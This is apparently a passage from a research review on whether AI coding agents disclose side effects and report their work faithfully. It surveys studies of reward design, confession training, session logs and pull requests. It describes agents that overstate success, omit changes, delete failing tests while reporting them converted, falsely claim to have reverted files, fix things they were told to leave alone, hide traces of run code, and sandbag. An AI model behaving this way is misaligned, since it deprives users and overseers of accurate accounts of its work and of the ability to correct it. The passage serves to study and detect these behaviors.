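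Training examples can change what a model discloses about itself. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to admit, when asked, that it had answered a factual question wrongly. They then gave it a hidden objective alongside the user's task and questioned it afterwards. From its answers they could detect hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. A model without this training lied under the same questioning, and its score was 0. Practice in admitting factual mistakes had therefore carried over to admitting hidden objectives. But the model made these admissions in answer to questions, and a user who reads a final report may not know that there is anything to ask about.

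### Do raters prefer short answers?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same request. A reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and developers then train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters preferred short answers, an agent might learn to write two sentences instead of a list of seven changes.

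Early research found the opposite. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that longer answers accounted for most of the improvement in reward. A reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's gains over models trained only on examples. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between reward and length across 4,000 answers.

The bias toward longer answers seems to begin with human raters. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that the answers raters chose were generally longer than the ones they rejected. The researchers also gave ten common reward models detailed, original and concise versions of GPT-4's answers, and all ten scored the concise versions lower.

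More recent work treats length bias as a fault to correct. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a training method that makes reward models less partial to long answers, arguing that users often want concise and accurate ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers another correction but questions whether human preferences are independent of length, since people tend to rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one. The claim that preference data favor concise answers therefore has little support, at least for chat. Raters might still want something different in a report from an agent that has finished an hour's work.

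Developers have since pushed for shorter answers, as OpenAI did with its chat models, and the results can be hard to predict. Fortune (2026) describes an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, who concluded that the agent had become "lazy", stopping its reasoning early and choosing the easiest actions over the best ones. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. If so, pressure for brevity affected the agent's work as well as its wording. The complaints were about how the agent worked, so we can't tell from them whether it also disclosed less.

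No published study seems to have measured how pressure for brevity affects the number of side effects agents disclose, so the effect is still a guess. Researchers could easily test this by giving the same model different length limits on tasks with known side effects and counting how many appear in each report.

A longer report does not necessarily cover more changes. The checkout agent's report covers one change in 12 words. A 27-word report could cover all seven: "Test passes. Edited cart.py and price.py; upgraded a library; deleted another test; changed the payment timeout; left a database process running and a test order in staging." The agent could also have written 300 words on the rounding error and its causes without mentioning any other change, and a reward for length would favor that version.

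### Rewards for completing the task

In reinforcement learning on tasks, by contrast, the agent attempts a task many times, a program checks the result of each attempt, and training makes the behavior in successful attempts more likely. For the checkout task, the program might give a reward of 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails.

Suppose the agent makes the same seven changes in two attempts but lists all seven in one report and only one in the other. Both attempts earn 1, because the agent writes the report after the work is done and the program never reads it. Over many attempts, neither kind of report gains an advantage, so such a reward would leave the agent's reporting habits roughly as they were after earlier training.

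But it can still lower change coverage by affecting what the agent changes. The program doesn't check whether the agent left a process running, so nothing discourages this. As side effects accumulate, a report that mentions only the changes that served the goal covers a smaller share of all the changes, so an agent could come to omit more even if it writes reports the same way.

If developers subtract a little reward for every word, the 12-word report earns more than the 27-word one, because disclosure earns no reward to offset the penalty. The effect could be slight, because 15 words are a tiny fraction of what an agent writes during a long task.

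The incentives are worse when no program can check the result, as with a research summary or a loosely specified redesign. A person or another model then has to grade the work, and may rely partly on the agent's own account of it. An agent that reports deleting a test may therefore receive a lower reward than if the grader had never learned of the deletion.

### Apparent success

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a Redwood Research essay from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argues that something like this has happened. He reports that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult tasks, they often left work unfinished, oversold what they had done and played down problems. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to look as if it has performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims, across many kinds of task. He thinks the main cause is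 reinforcement learning with poor grading of hard-to-check work. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded models for skipping the parts where a failure would have been obvious, and for not mentioning that they had done so.

In the reports he describes, the model often presented unfinished work with a long list of everything it had done, sometimes with checkmarks. The list made the task look complete but wasn't very informative.

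In one case, an agent ran an existing script to set up new development machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent told Greenblatt that the task was done. He found out when he tried to use the machines, and when he asked, the agent knew about the failure. In another case, a model merged several approaches to a problem and summarized how they differed, but did not clearly flag that one of them got its good results by cheating. It said so immediately when asked. Neither agent had lost track of what it left out, so poor memory can't explain every omission.

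The essay describes Greenblatt's own experience. He says he often works near the limit of what the models can do, where he expects more problems, and can't always tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to do the work. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less. Most of his cases involve missing or fraudulent work rather than extra changes. He mentions agents that delete files or change options they shouldn't, a tendency Anthropic calls "overeagerness", but he has seen much less of it.

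If his account is right, agents should also omit embarrassing side effects more often than harmless ones. An agent that wants to look successful has a reason to hide the deleted test, which makes its work look worse, but not the library upgrade. An agent that only answers the question "Is it done?" would leave out both. Researchers could compare how often agents disclose each kind of side effect. If agents omit both at the same rate, a desire to look successful is probably not the main explanation.

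Greenblatt suspects that these models act on a jumble of learned habits and "subconscious" drives rather than deliberately trying to deceive. But it might be just as accurate, and simpler, to say that they do whatever training would have rewarded, as best they can. Truthful answers to direct questions don't show which explanation is right. A model with sloppy habits might give them, but so might a model that aims at reward, since the truthful answer can score best when the question is direct.

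Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, the company wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that "incentivize misaligned behaviors". It also wrote that reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the developers intended, becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that the behavior he complained about would be greatly reduced on tasks like his within a year, and 45 per cent that it would almost disappear. He expected it to last longer on work that even experts find hard to judge.

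### Two yes-or-no judgments

Developers work to improve their agents' evaluation scores. If no score falls when an agent leaves a side effect out of its report, developers have less reason to notice the omission.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, provide an unusually precise definition of an unfaithful report. For each session they make two judgments. The first, φ_exec, is 1 if the log supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 otherwise. The second, φ_report, is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion. A report is unfaithful when

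φ_exec < φ_report

which happens only if the agent did not complete the task but reported that it did. Applied to the checkout task, the definition gives these results:

| What happened and what the agent reported | φ_exec | φ_report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes; report mentions one change of seven | 1 | 1 | Faithful |
| Test passes; report mentions all seven | 1 | 1 | Faithful |
| Test fails; report claims that it passes | 0 | 1 | Unfaithful |
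| Test fails; report admits it | 0 | 0 | Faithful |

The top two rows get identical scores, so an unreported side effect doesn't affect the score. The definition can account for side effects only if the user rules them out with a frame condition. If the request had been "Make the checkout test pass, and touch nothing except cart.py", the agent would not have completed the task as required, so φ_exec would be 0 and a report of success would be unfaithful.

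It also covers some undisclosed actions. If a user asks for an answer from a particular file and the agent can't open it, the agent may search the web instead. Xu and colleagues count this as faithful if the agent clearly discloses the substitution and as unfaithful if it lets the user believe the answer came from the file.

They collected 3,210 sessions from three small open models and judged 940 of them (29 per cent) unfaithful. This share does not show how often unfaithful reports normally occur, because they blocked some tasks and then resampled the sessions to balance the two classes. They used the sessions to train a probe, a simple statistical classifier that estimates the risk of an unfaithful report from the model's internal activity. When the risk is high, the system prompts the agent to review its work. This cut unfaithful reports by 40.6 per cent on average. In the review, the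 agent checks whether the evidence supports its progress, whether a tool or file was unavailable, and whether it needs to disclose another source. An agent could complete these checks properly and still not mention a process it had left running.

Other work on honest reporting also emphasizes missing work. Smyth and colleagues look for required files that agents failed to read. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes integrity rules that forbid a coding model to weaken or disable tests and require it to report the true status of its work, including failures, limitations and unfinished parts. The checkout agent may have broken the rule about tests when it deleted one, but the reporting rule doesn't explicitly require a list of changes.

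Yang and colleagues recommend that agents report what their actions establish. Their example of a faithful claim is "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms", which is much narrower than a claim that the feature works. An agent that followed this advice would overclaim less often, but it could describe its test and the test conditions exactly and still leave out the new payment timeout.

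*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) shows that an evaluation can check reports for something beyond the goal. In module shadowing, a file has the same name as a module that a program needs, so the program loads that file instead and runs whatever code it contains. Agents set off such code in 62 trials, but only 13 of their final reports (21 per cent) mentioned the security issue. In 46 of the trials, the agent had expressed awareness of a risk at some point, so in at least 33 of those its report left out the security issue.

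Even among the 13, some reports mentioned the issue but falsely denied that the code had run. The researchers knew it had run because they kept independent records of the file system. Comparing the files before and after would sometimes have missed this. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker file that the code had left behind.

### What system cards count

AI companies usually publish a system card with each new model, describing its tests and known risks. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 produced dishonest code summaries 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. This large improvement is some evidence for Greenblatt's prediction, but how much it shows about side effects depends on whether the test counts an omission as dishonest.

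The same card also reports failures in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes the card's review of 886 internal sessions, which found six recurring kinds of failure, including skipping checks that required almost no effort, presenting guesses as facts and bypassing safety restrictions. A model can evidently do well on a test of honest summaries and still give its users unreliable accounts of its work.

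OpenAI's system cards give more attention to side effects, but as actions to prevent. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has sections on avoiding accidental data destruction and on asking the user for confirmation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or losing data. These measures are useful because a side effect that never happens needs no disclosure, but they don't show whether the model would tell the user about side effects that still occur.

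Honesty tests often check for false statements. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompts that asked it to say things it knew were false. An agent that leaves a side effect out of its report says nothing false, so it would pass such a test.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sections of the card for the newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on reward hacking during training, impossible tasks, behavior in pilot use and honesty. Testing in any of these areas might catch, by chance, a change that a model made but didn't report. To measure such changes systematically, testers would have to record the environment before and after each task and look for differences that the report leaves out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says testers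 found that the models communicate more clearly than their predecessors, but a very clear report can still omit six changes out of seven.

Low rates of bad behavior in a system card may also overstate how well a model behaves outside testing. As cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic judged that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The card contains little information about how this changed the model's behavior. An agent that suspects it is being tested might well report more carefully than it would for an ordinary user.

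### A separate reward for honesty

If an agent loses reward by disclosing a problem, developers could score the disclosure separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a second report, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied, and assesses whether it satisfied each. It also lists uncertainties and difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

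*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning with an example. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task. A real attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50 per cent chance of fooling them, so the trick has a higher expected reward. When the model then writes its confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how the trick worked in a way the judge can easily check. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it has a higher expected reward than a false denial. The model also keeps any reward it got from the trick.

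OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted these false counts. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

OpenAI puts the probability that the model disobeyed and then failed to confess at 4.4 per cent across several evaluations designed to provoke bad behavior. This figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model obeyed. If the model had disobeyed in 20 per cent of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess to 22 per cent of its violations.

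Models may be this candid partly because they were asked. Greenblatt's models had no confession training that he knew of, and they often admitted to unfinished work as soon as he raised it. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to say that it had failed an objective rather than that it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In most of these apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below a score that would have prevented its deployment.

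OpenAI researchers have also applied the idea to agents. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave. For GPT-4.1, this reduced the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56 to 6 per cent.

Both methods ask the agent about misconduct, but much of a change set isn't misconduct. A confession starts from what the answer was supposed to achieve, so it is also goal-framed, though it covers many more goals than an ordinary report. The checkout agent would mention the deleted test if it listed "keep the other tests" among its implicit objectives. It might include the payment timeout as a judgment call. It would probably mention the stray order only if it had thought of leaving the staging database unchanged as an objective. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might respond honestly to their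 questions "but not to questions we did not know to ask for".

The user may not benefit either, because the honesty reward applies only to the confession, a second report that the model writes when a system message requests one. The main answer, which the user reads, could remain as incomplete as before.

Developers could use the same design to reward a second report, in which the agent describes what has changed since it started rather than which objectives it met. They could run each training task in a disposable copy of a computer, record the state before and after, and calculate change coverage directly. This would give the judge better evidence than the agent's own account. The reward would have to penalize invented changes and give more credit for reporting a deleted test than a temporary file. It would also have to be separate from any penalty for the side effects themselves, because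 otherwise the agent could gain by not reporting changes that the comparison had missed, such as a message to an outside service.

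## Reports from real coding sessions compared with the logs

In everyday use, developers rarely record the state of their machines before and after a task, and no published study appears to have measured change coverage there. Researchers do have thousands of action logs from real coding sessions, along with the messages the agents wrote. They have used these to estimate how much of its work an agent mentions and how often its statements are wrong.

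### Where the sessions come from

Most of this research uses one dataset, *SWE-chat*. Participating developers install a logging tool from Entire.io that saves each session's transcript in the project's repository and links it to the code the developer committed. The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 repositories. By September it had grown to 707 repositories and almost 18,000 sessions, about 16 per cent of them from Entire.io's own project.

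The developers are volunteers working on public code, and are probably keener on new tools than most developers. The dataset also misses some of the worst sessions, because when a developer throws away everything the agent did, nobody commits the log.

The transcripts contain tool calls and their results, but no snapshot of the rest of the developer's machine.

### One action in eleven

The main study of what reports leave out is by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who analyzed the first release: 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report and had a language model split it into separate claims. They then tried to match each claim to a tool call. If a claim named a file or command, a simple rule picked the first log entry that contained the name. A second model judgment handled most of the rest. Omission is the share of actions left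 without a match:

omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim matches) / (all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, mean omission was 0.906, so the average report referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions. Median omission was 0.949.

Much of the omission in these figures is inevitable. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Because a claim can match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions must score at least 55/59, or 0.93, for omission, however candid it is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log.

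The matching rule increases the number of actions counted as omitted. Suppose an agent reads cart.py, edits it six times and reports "I fixed cart.py". The rule matches this claim to the first log entry that names the file, which is the read, so all six edits count as omitted, even though most people would say the agent had reported them.

The log also covers the whole session, while the report is only the last message. The agents wrote about 41,600 text replies, roughly seven per session. Some were progress notes, but a developer who makes three requests may get three reports. An action that the agent disclosed in the first report counts as omitted unless the agent mentions it again in the last.

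The study counts actions rather than changes, so its omission score of 0.906 does not measure hidden side effects. In the later release of *SWE-chat*, about 23 per cent of tool calls read or search files, and about 16 per cent use tools for editing or writing them. Most of the others are shell commands, which may change a great deal or nothing. With that mix, an agent that reported all its calls to editing and writing tools but nothing else would still have an omission score of about 0.84.

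The score can also make a report look more complete than it is. An agent might run a script that deletes a folder, restarts a server and emails a customer, then report "I ran the cleanup script." The claim matches the call, so the call counts as disclosed, but the report doesn't mention any of the three changes.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich identified 1,148 calls (0.3 per cent of the total) that matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions and forced pushes, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The paper doesn't give an omission rate for those commands alone, though that would be much more informative about side effects than the overall figure.

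### What a reader can reconstruct

As a second test, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model each report without the log and asked it to list the actions that the report implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and executing. They told it not to add actions just because a competent agent would plausibly have taken them. They then compared the number of actions of each type with the log. The mean F1 score was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and the median was 0.143.

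The length of the reports explains much of this result too. If the model lists four actions, all correct, and the log contains 59, then F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.127. The typical score is therefore about what a short, accurate report would get. The test also gives no credit for detail. A reader who learned which line of cart.py had changed, and why, would score no better than one who learned only that the agent had written to some file.

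A finer test is to ask specific questions about the work. In controlled tasks, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, found that a model reading all of an agent's reports answered 52.0 per cent of such questions correctly, against 92.7 per cent with the full record. Short reports clearly omit information, but much less than an F1 score of 0.202 suggests.

Of the agents' claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted, 62.7 per cent described an action, 32.0 per cent an outcome such as "the bug is fixed", and 5.3 per cent something the agent had not done. Agents therefore wrote mostly about what they did, not only about whether they reached the goal. But the study doesn't separate actions that served the request from side effects, so the reports could still be goal-framed, with the goal determining which actions the agent mentions.

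The smallest group, claims about what the agent did not do, is the most relevant to side effects, because an agent that writes "I did not modify the config" is telling the user that part of the environment is unchanged. The 5,450 reports contained 1,075 of these claims, so at least four in five reports had none. Some of the claims presumably disclosed unfinished work instead, such as a test the agent hadn't run.

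### Do reports drift toward the plan?

An agent's plan usually lists steps toward the goal. If agents base their reports on their plans, they will tend to leave out unplanned actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports resemble plans in this way.

They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of the six action types. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in two sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. They defined

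divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

where the bars count the steps in a sequence. Suppose the checkout agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the test, but never runs the test. Two of its three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. If it then reports all three steps, the report matches the plan completely and the log only two-thirds of the way, so repair is also 1/3. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

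Agents often departed from their plans, with a mean divergence of 0.357 across the 2,646 sessions that had a usable plan. Median repair was zero, so reports did not generally favor the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.548). Reports tended to resemble the log when agents followed their plans closely, and to move back toward the plan when they did not.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If divergence is zero, the log contains every planned step in order. Any series of steps that the report shares with the plan must then also be in the log, so repair can't be positive. As divergence grows, higher values become possible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, which made little difference, but the adjustment doesn't remove this constraint. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how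 much of the correlation comes from the definitions. Until someone does this, the drift is a plausible explanation for omitted side effects, but not an established one. The six types are also too coarse to distinguish an edit to cart.py, which the agent planned, from an edit to price.py, which it may not have planned.

### A check that failed

To check whether the model that judged the claims was reliable, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich judged 99 of the claims by hand before seeing its verdicts. For each one, they decided whether any action in the log supported it.

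| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 56 per cent of the claims. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model accepted far too many claims. In one case, an agent reported creating a pull request, but its log contained only commands for inspecting an existing test run.

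Because of this failure, we can't use the study to estimate how often reports are false. The model judged 35.3 per cent of all claims unsupported, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich publish the figure but draw no conclusion from it. They argue that the omission result still holds, because a generous judge credits agents with mentioning too many actions and so understates omission. This is mostly right, though the model also missed support for seven claims. The hand check did not test whether the model had matched each claim to the right action, and the omission formula depends on those matches.

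### False claims in more than a third of reports

Yang and colleagues used human annotators to estimate how many reports contain false claims. They drew 500 *SWE-chat* sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the log, and another verified the result. They counted false and unsupported claims as unfaithful, but didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because it hadn't been tested.

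By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers present this as a result for their sample rather than an estimate for the whole dataset, partly because they could not determine whether some claims were faithful.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers used a different sample, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3 per cent overstated the success of the task, 13.3 per cent misreported an observation, 12.4 per cent gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3 per cent credited work or evidence to the wrong thing. A claim could belong to more than one category. The 69.3 per cent figure may be too high, because users are more likely to notice that a feature doesn't work than that an explanation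 of it is wrong.

Many of the overstated claims were short statements that the goal had been met. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request the user cared about followed a branch in a contributor's copy. This left the user's request unfulfilled and the project with a branch nobody had asked for. If the agent had reported where it pushed the changes, the user might have noticed both problems immediately.

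Statements about the state of a project can be wrong too. An agent added four to-do files to the existing six, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. It had created and saved the files correctly but miscounted them.

After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took a mean of 4.29 further user messages and 35 tool calls. The agents' recorded response and execution time averaged 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking, so users presumably spent longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 per cent of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90 per cent in a random sample from other sessions.

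These figures may miss the time developers lose to unreported side effects. A developer who finds a leftover process three weeks later may not connect it with the agent, let alone return to the same conversation to complain.

### Can a claim checker find what nobody claimed?

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, an automated checker that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It reads a report and the log that precedes it, picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the log, and labels it faithful or unfaithful with an excerpt as evidence. Its instructions draw on the categories of error the researchers had found. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

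| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims in 409 reports. The results are strong, but the same team annotated the correct answers, and all the sessions came from one dataset.

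But FaithDetector starts from what the agent wrote. It would confirm both claims in the checkout report and flag nothing, because neither claim would lead it to the command in the log that deleted the other test.

A claim checker can detect an omission only when the report claims to be complete, for example with "I changed nothing else" or "All tests converted", because the omission makes that claim false.

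To find other omissions, a checker would have to start from the log and check whether the report mentions each entry. The omission formula does this, but it gives every action equal weight. A useful checker would first have to identify the actions that changed something, then select the changes the user would want to know about. Its designers would have to decide on the user's behalf which changes those are.

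### "Integration Tests Converted"

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, Transluce, 2026) describes a real case similar to the invented checkout example. A developer asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check that its parts work together. The agent couldn't get one of the tests to pass after the change, so it deleted that test. In its final report, the agent included the heading "Integration Tests Converted" with a checkmark and wrote that it had converted 16 tests in the file that had contained the deleted one.

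In this case at least, the agent left the deletion out of its report even though it had the information. Just before writing the report, it wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test "but most of the core functionality remains intact", and that it would now write a summary and mark the task as complete.

The report was long, like those Greenblatt describes, with a checkmark for each phase of the work, file names and test counts. But its headings were goals, and a deleted test doesn't fit under "Integration Tests Converted". If that heading implies that every test was converted, as most developers would probably think, the report was false. Otherwise it was only incomplete.

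Zhang used a language model to look for overselling, which includes declaring unfinished work complete, overstating certainty and concealing errors. The model found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 *SWE-chat* sessions and in 0.1 per cent of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as destruction that would be hard to reverse.

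### Why 37 per cent and 1.8 per cent can both hold

Rates of misreporting vary widely between studies, mainly because researchers count different things. The table adds results from Tang and colleagues, who searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. The last column shows how each study would probably count the checkout agent's failure to mention the deleted test.

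| Study | What it counts | Rate | Would the unreported deletion count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions that no claim in the last message matches | 90.6% | Yes, as one action among dozens |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.24% | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections that involve a misreported status | 22.58% | No, even if the developer objected to the deletion itself |
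| Zhang | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% | Only if the model found the report seriously misleading |

The two rates are compatible. A report that miscounts a list of to-do items is included in the 37 per cent, but it is not severe overselling. Zhang also designed the test to avoid false alarms in severe cases, which would tend to lower the rate of severe overselling. If both rates held for the same 1,000 sessions, about 372 would have a report with some unfaithful claim and 18 would involve severe overselling. Someone deciding whether to check an agent's reports should probably pay more attention to the first number, and someone worried about serious harm to the second.

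The figure from Tang and colleagues is the share of 16,118 objections that concerned misreporting, so it doesn't measure how many reports were inaccurate. They found that this share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as objections became less frequent overall. The share may have grown because other problems, such as faulty code, declined faster, rather than because agents' reports got worse. The increase is not statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools taken separately. Some of it may be due to a shift toward command-line sessions, where misreporting makes up more of the objections.

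The data on damage are more relevant to side effects. In 1,372 episodes, the agent harmed something other than the developer's time and trust. About 76 per cent of these episodes involved the code or the immediate task, while 2.1 per cent involved the computer's environment or configuration and 3.6 per cent involved external systems. Agents may rarely cause damage outside the project, but developers may also miss such damage because they look at their code far more often than at their running processes.

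The four studies use overlapping data, so similar findings would be weaker confirmation than they might seem. Three use *SWE-chat* for the rates in the table, and Tang and colleagues took more than a quarter of their sessions from it. Yang and colleagues also found their admitted cases by starting from Tang and colleagues' annotations.

### Pull requests and their diffs

A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project. It has a written description and a diff, which lists every line that would be added or removed. Researchers can therefore compare the agent's description with a record of changes, not just a log of actions. But a diff covers only the project's files, so for the checkout task it wouldn't show the leftover process or the stray order.

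Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They scored each one on whether the description was a suitable length for the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its language suited the type of task. They classed 406 (1.7 per cent) as highly inconsistent.

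This score is a crude way to look for omissions. A description that mentions the main edit but leaves out a deleted test could do well on all three parts, while a short, accurate description of a large change could do badly. In a sample of 600 that the researchers labeled by hand, the score caught only 54.8 per cent of the clearly misleading descriptions.

Their manual classification is more useful. It covered 432 pull requests whose descriptions didn't fully match the changes. In 45.4 per cent of these, the description included changes the agent hadn't made, which was the most common problem, and in 22.0 per cent it left out significant changes. This is one of the few published counts of the fault that concerns us, though the percentages are shares of the mismatched pull requests rather than of all pull requests.

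The most common type of mismatch varied by agent and task. Omitted changes were the most common for Cursor (52.8 per cent of its mismatches) and Devin (41.0 per cent), while GitHub Copilot's mismatches were mostly descriptions of changes it hadn't made. Omissions were also the most common type in refactoring, which means reorganizing code without altering what it does, probably because refactoring often changes many files for a purpose that fits in one sentence.

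Maintainers accepted 28.3 per cent of the highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0 per cent of the others. Reviewers may have rejected some of the inconsistent ones for being unfinished rather than for their descriptions, since they would reject an empty pull request whatever its description said. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

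*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more favorable result. It found that agents' descriptions were consistently very similar in meaning to their diffs, and concluded that the descriptions generally fit the edits. This is good evidence that agents usually describe the right change, but weaker evidence that they describe every change, because one deleted test among several hundred altered lines would hardly affect a similarity score.

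*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) measures how closely pull-request descriptions match the commit messages, the short notes saved with each set of changes. This comparison can miss an omission, because if an agent wrote both texts and left the deleted test out of both, they would still match. The study also compares commit messages with messages that a model generated from the code itself. This is a better test because the generated messages don't depend on the agent's account.

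### Two cases where the message and the change are known

In *The commit message was the whole instrument panel*, published on November 2, 2026, the software developer Matt Cockayne describes asking an agent to find out why a pipeline (a series of automatic checks and builds) was failing. He explicitly told it not to fix the problem, but it did anyway. The agent wrote in its commit message that it had added a configuration file, but that file was already in the project. Cockayne received no other account of what the agent had done.

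The agent had therefore reported a change it hadn't made and left out the one it had made. The report's change coverage was zero because the only change it mentioned was not in the change set. The request had an unusually clear frame condition, to change nothing. A report organized around the request would have included the diagnosis and an acknowledgment that the agent had broken this condition.

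Cockayne was more troubled by the commit message than by the unauthorized fix. When an agent works unattended, he skims its commit messages to decide where to look more closely. He can easily reverse an unwanted fix if he knows about it, but a wrong message misleads him about his own project and gives him no reason to check.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines the second case, which comes from a complaint on GitHub. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live system without modifying existing code. The agent modified a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had reverted the file and that a diff showed no changes, but the changes were still there. The agent gave this false answer even though the conversation was by then about the state of the project, not the original goal.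 Asking about changes therefore doesn't guarantee a true account of them, though in this case the developer could check the answer by running the diff.

Both cases became public because a developer noticed the problem and was annoyed enough to write about it, and both rest largely on that developer's account. Al Hasan and Biswas also relied on user reports. They collected 16,586 issues from the public trackers of 13 AI coding tools and models, filtered them with language models, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. They labeled 86 as deception (the agent claimed an action without evidence of having performed it), 53 as fabrication of evidence, and 50 as false assurance, with some incidents in more than one category. Such failures do happen, but these counts can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many failures users never reported.

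Unreported side effects are especially likely to be missing, because users have to discover a change before they can complain about it. In another of the 547 incidents, an agent set up an expensive cloud database for a small development project without warning the developer about the cost. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. If the database had been free, the developer might never have noticed it.

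## Experiments that check whether agents disclose side effects

In everyday use, a cloud database that an agent created without being asked can go unnoticed for months. In an experiment, researchers set up the environment and record what changes in it, so they know what the agent's report left out.

How often users end up unaware of a side effect depends on two rates:

share of tasks with an unreported side effect = (share of tasks with a side effect) × (share of those tasks whose report omits it)

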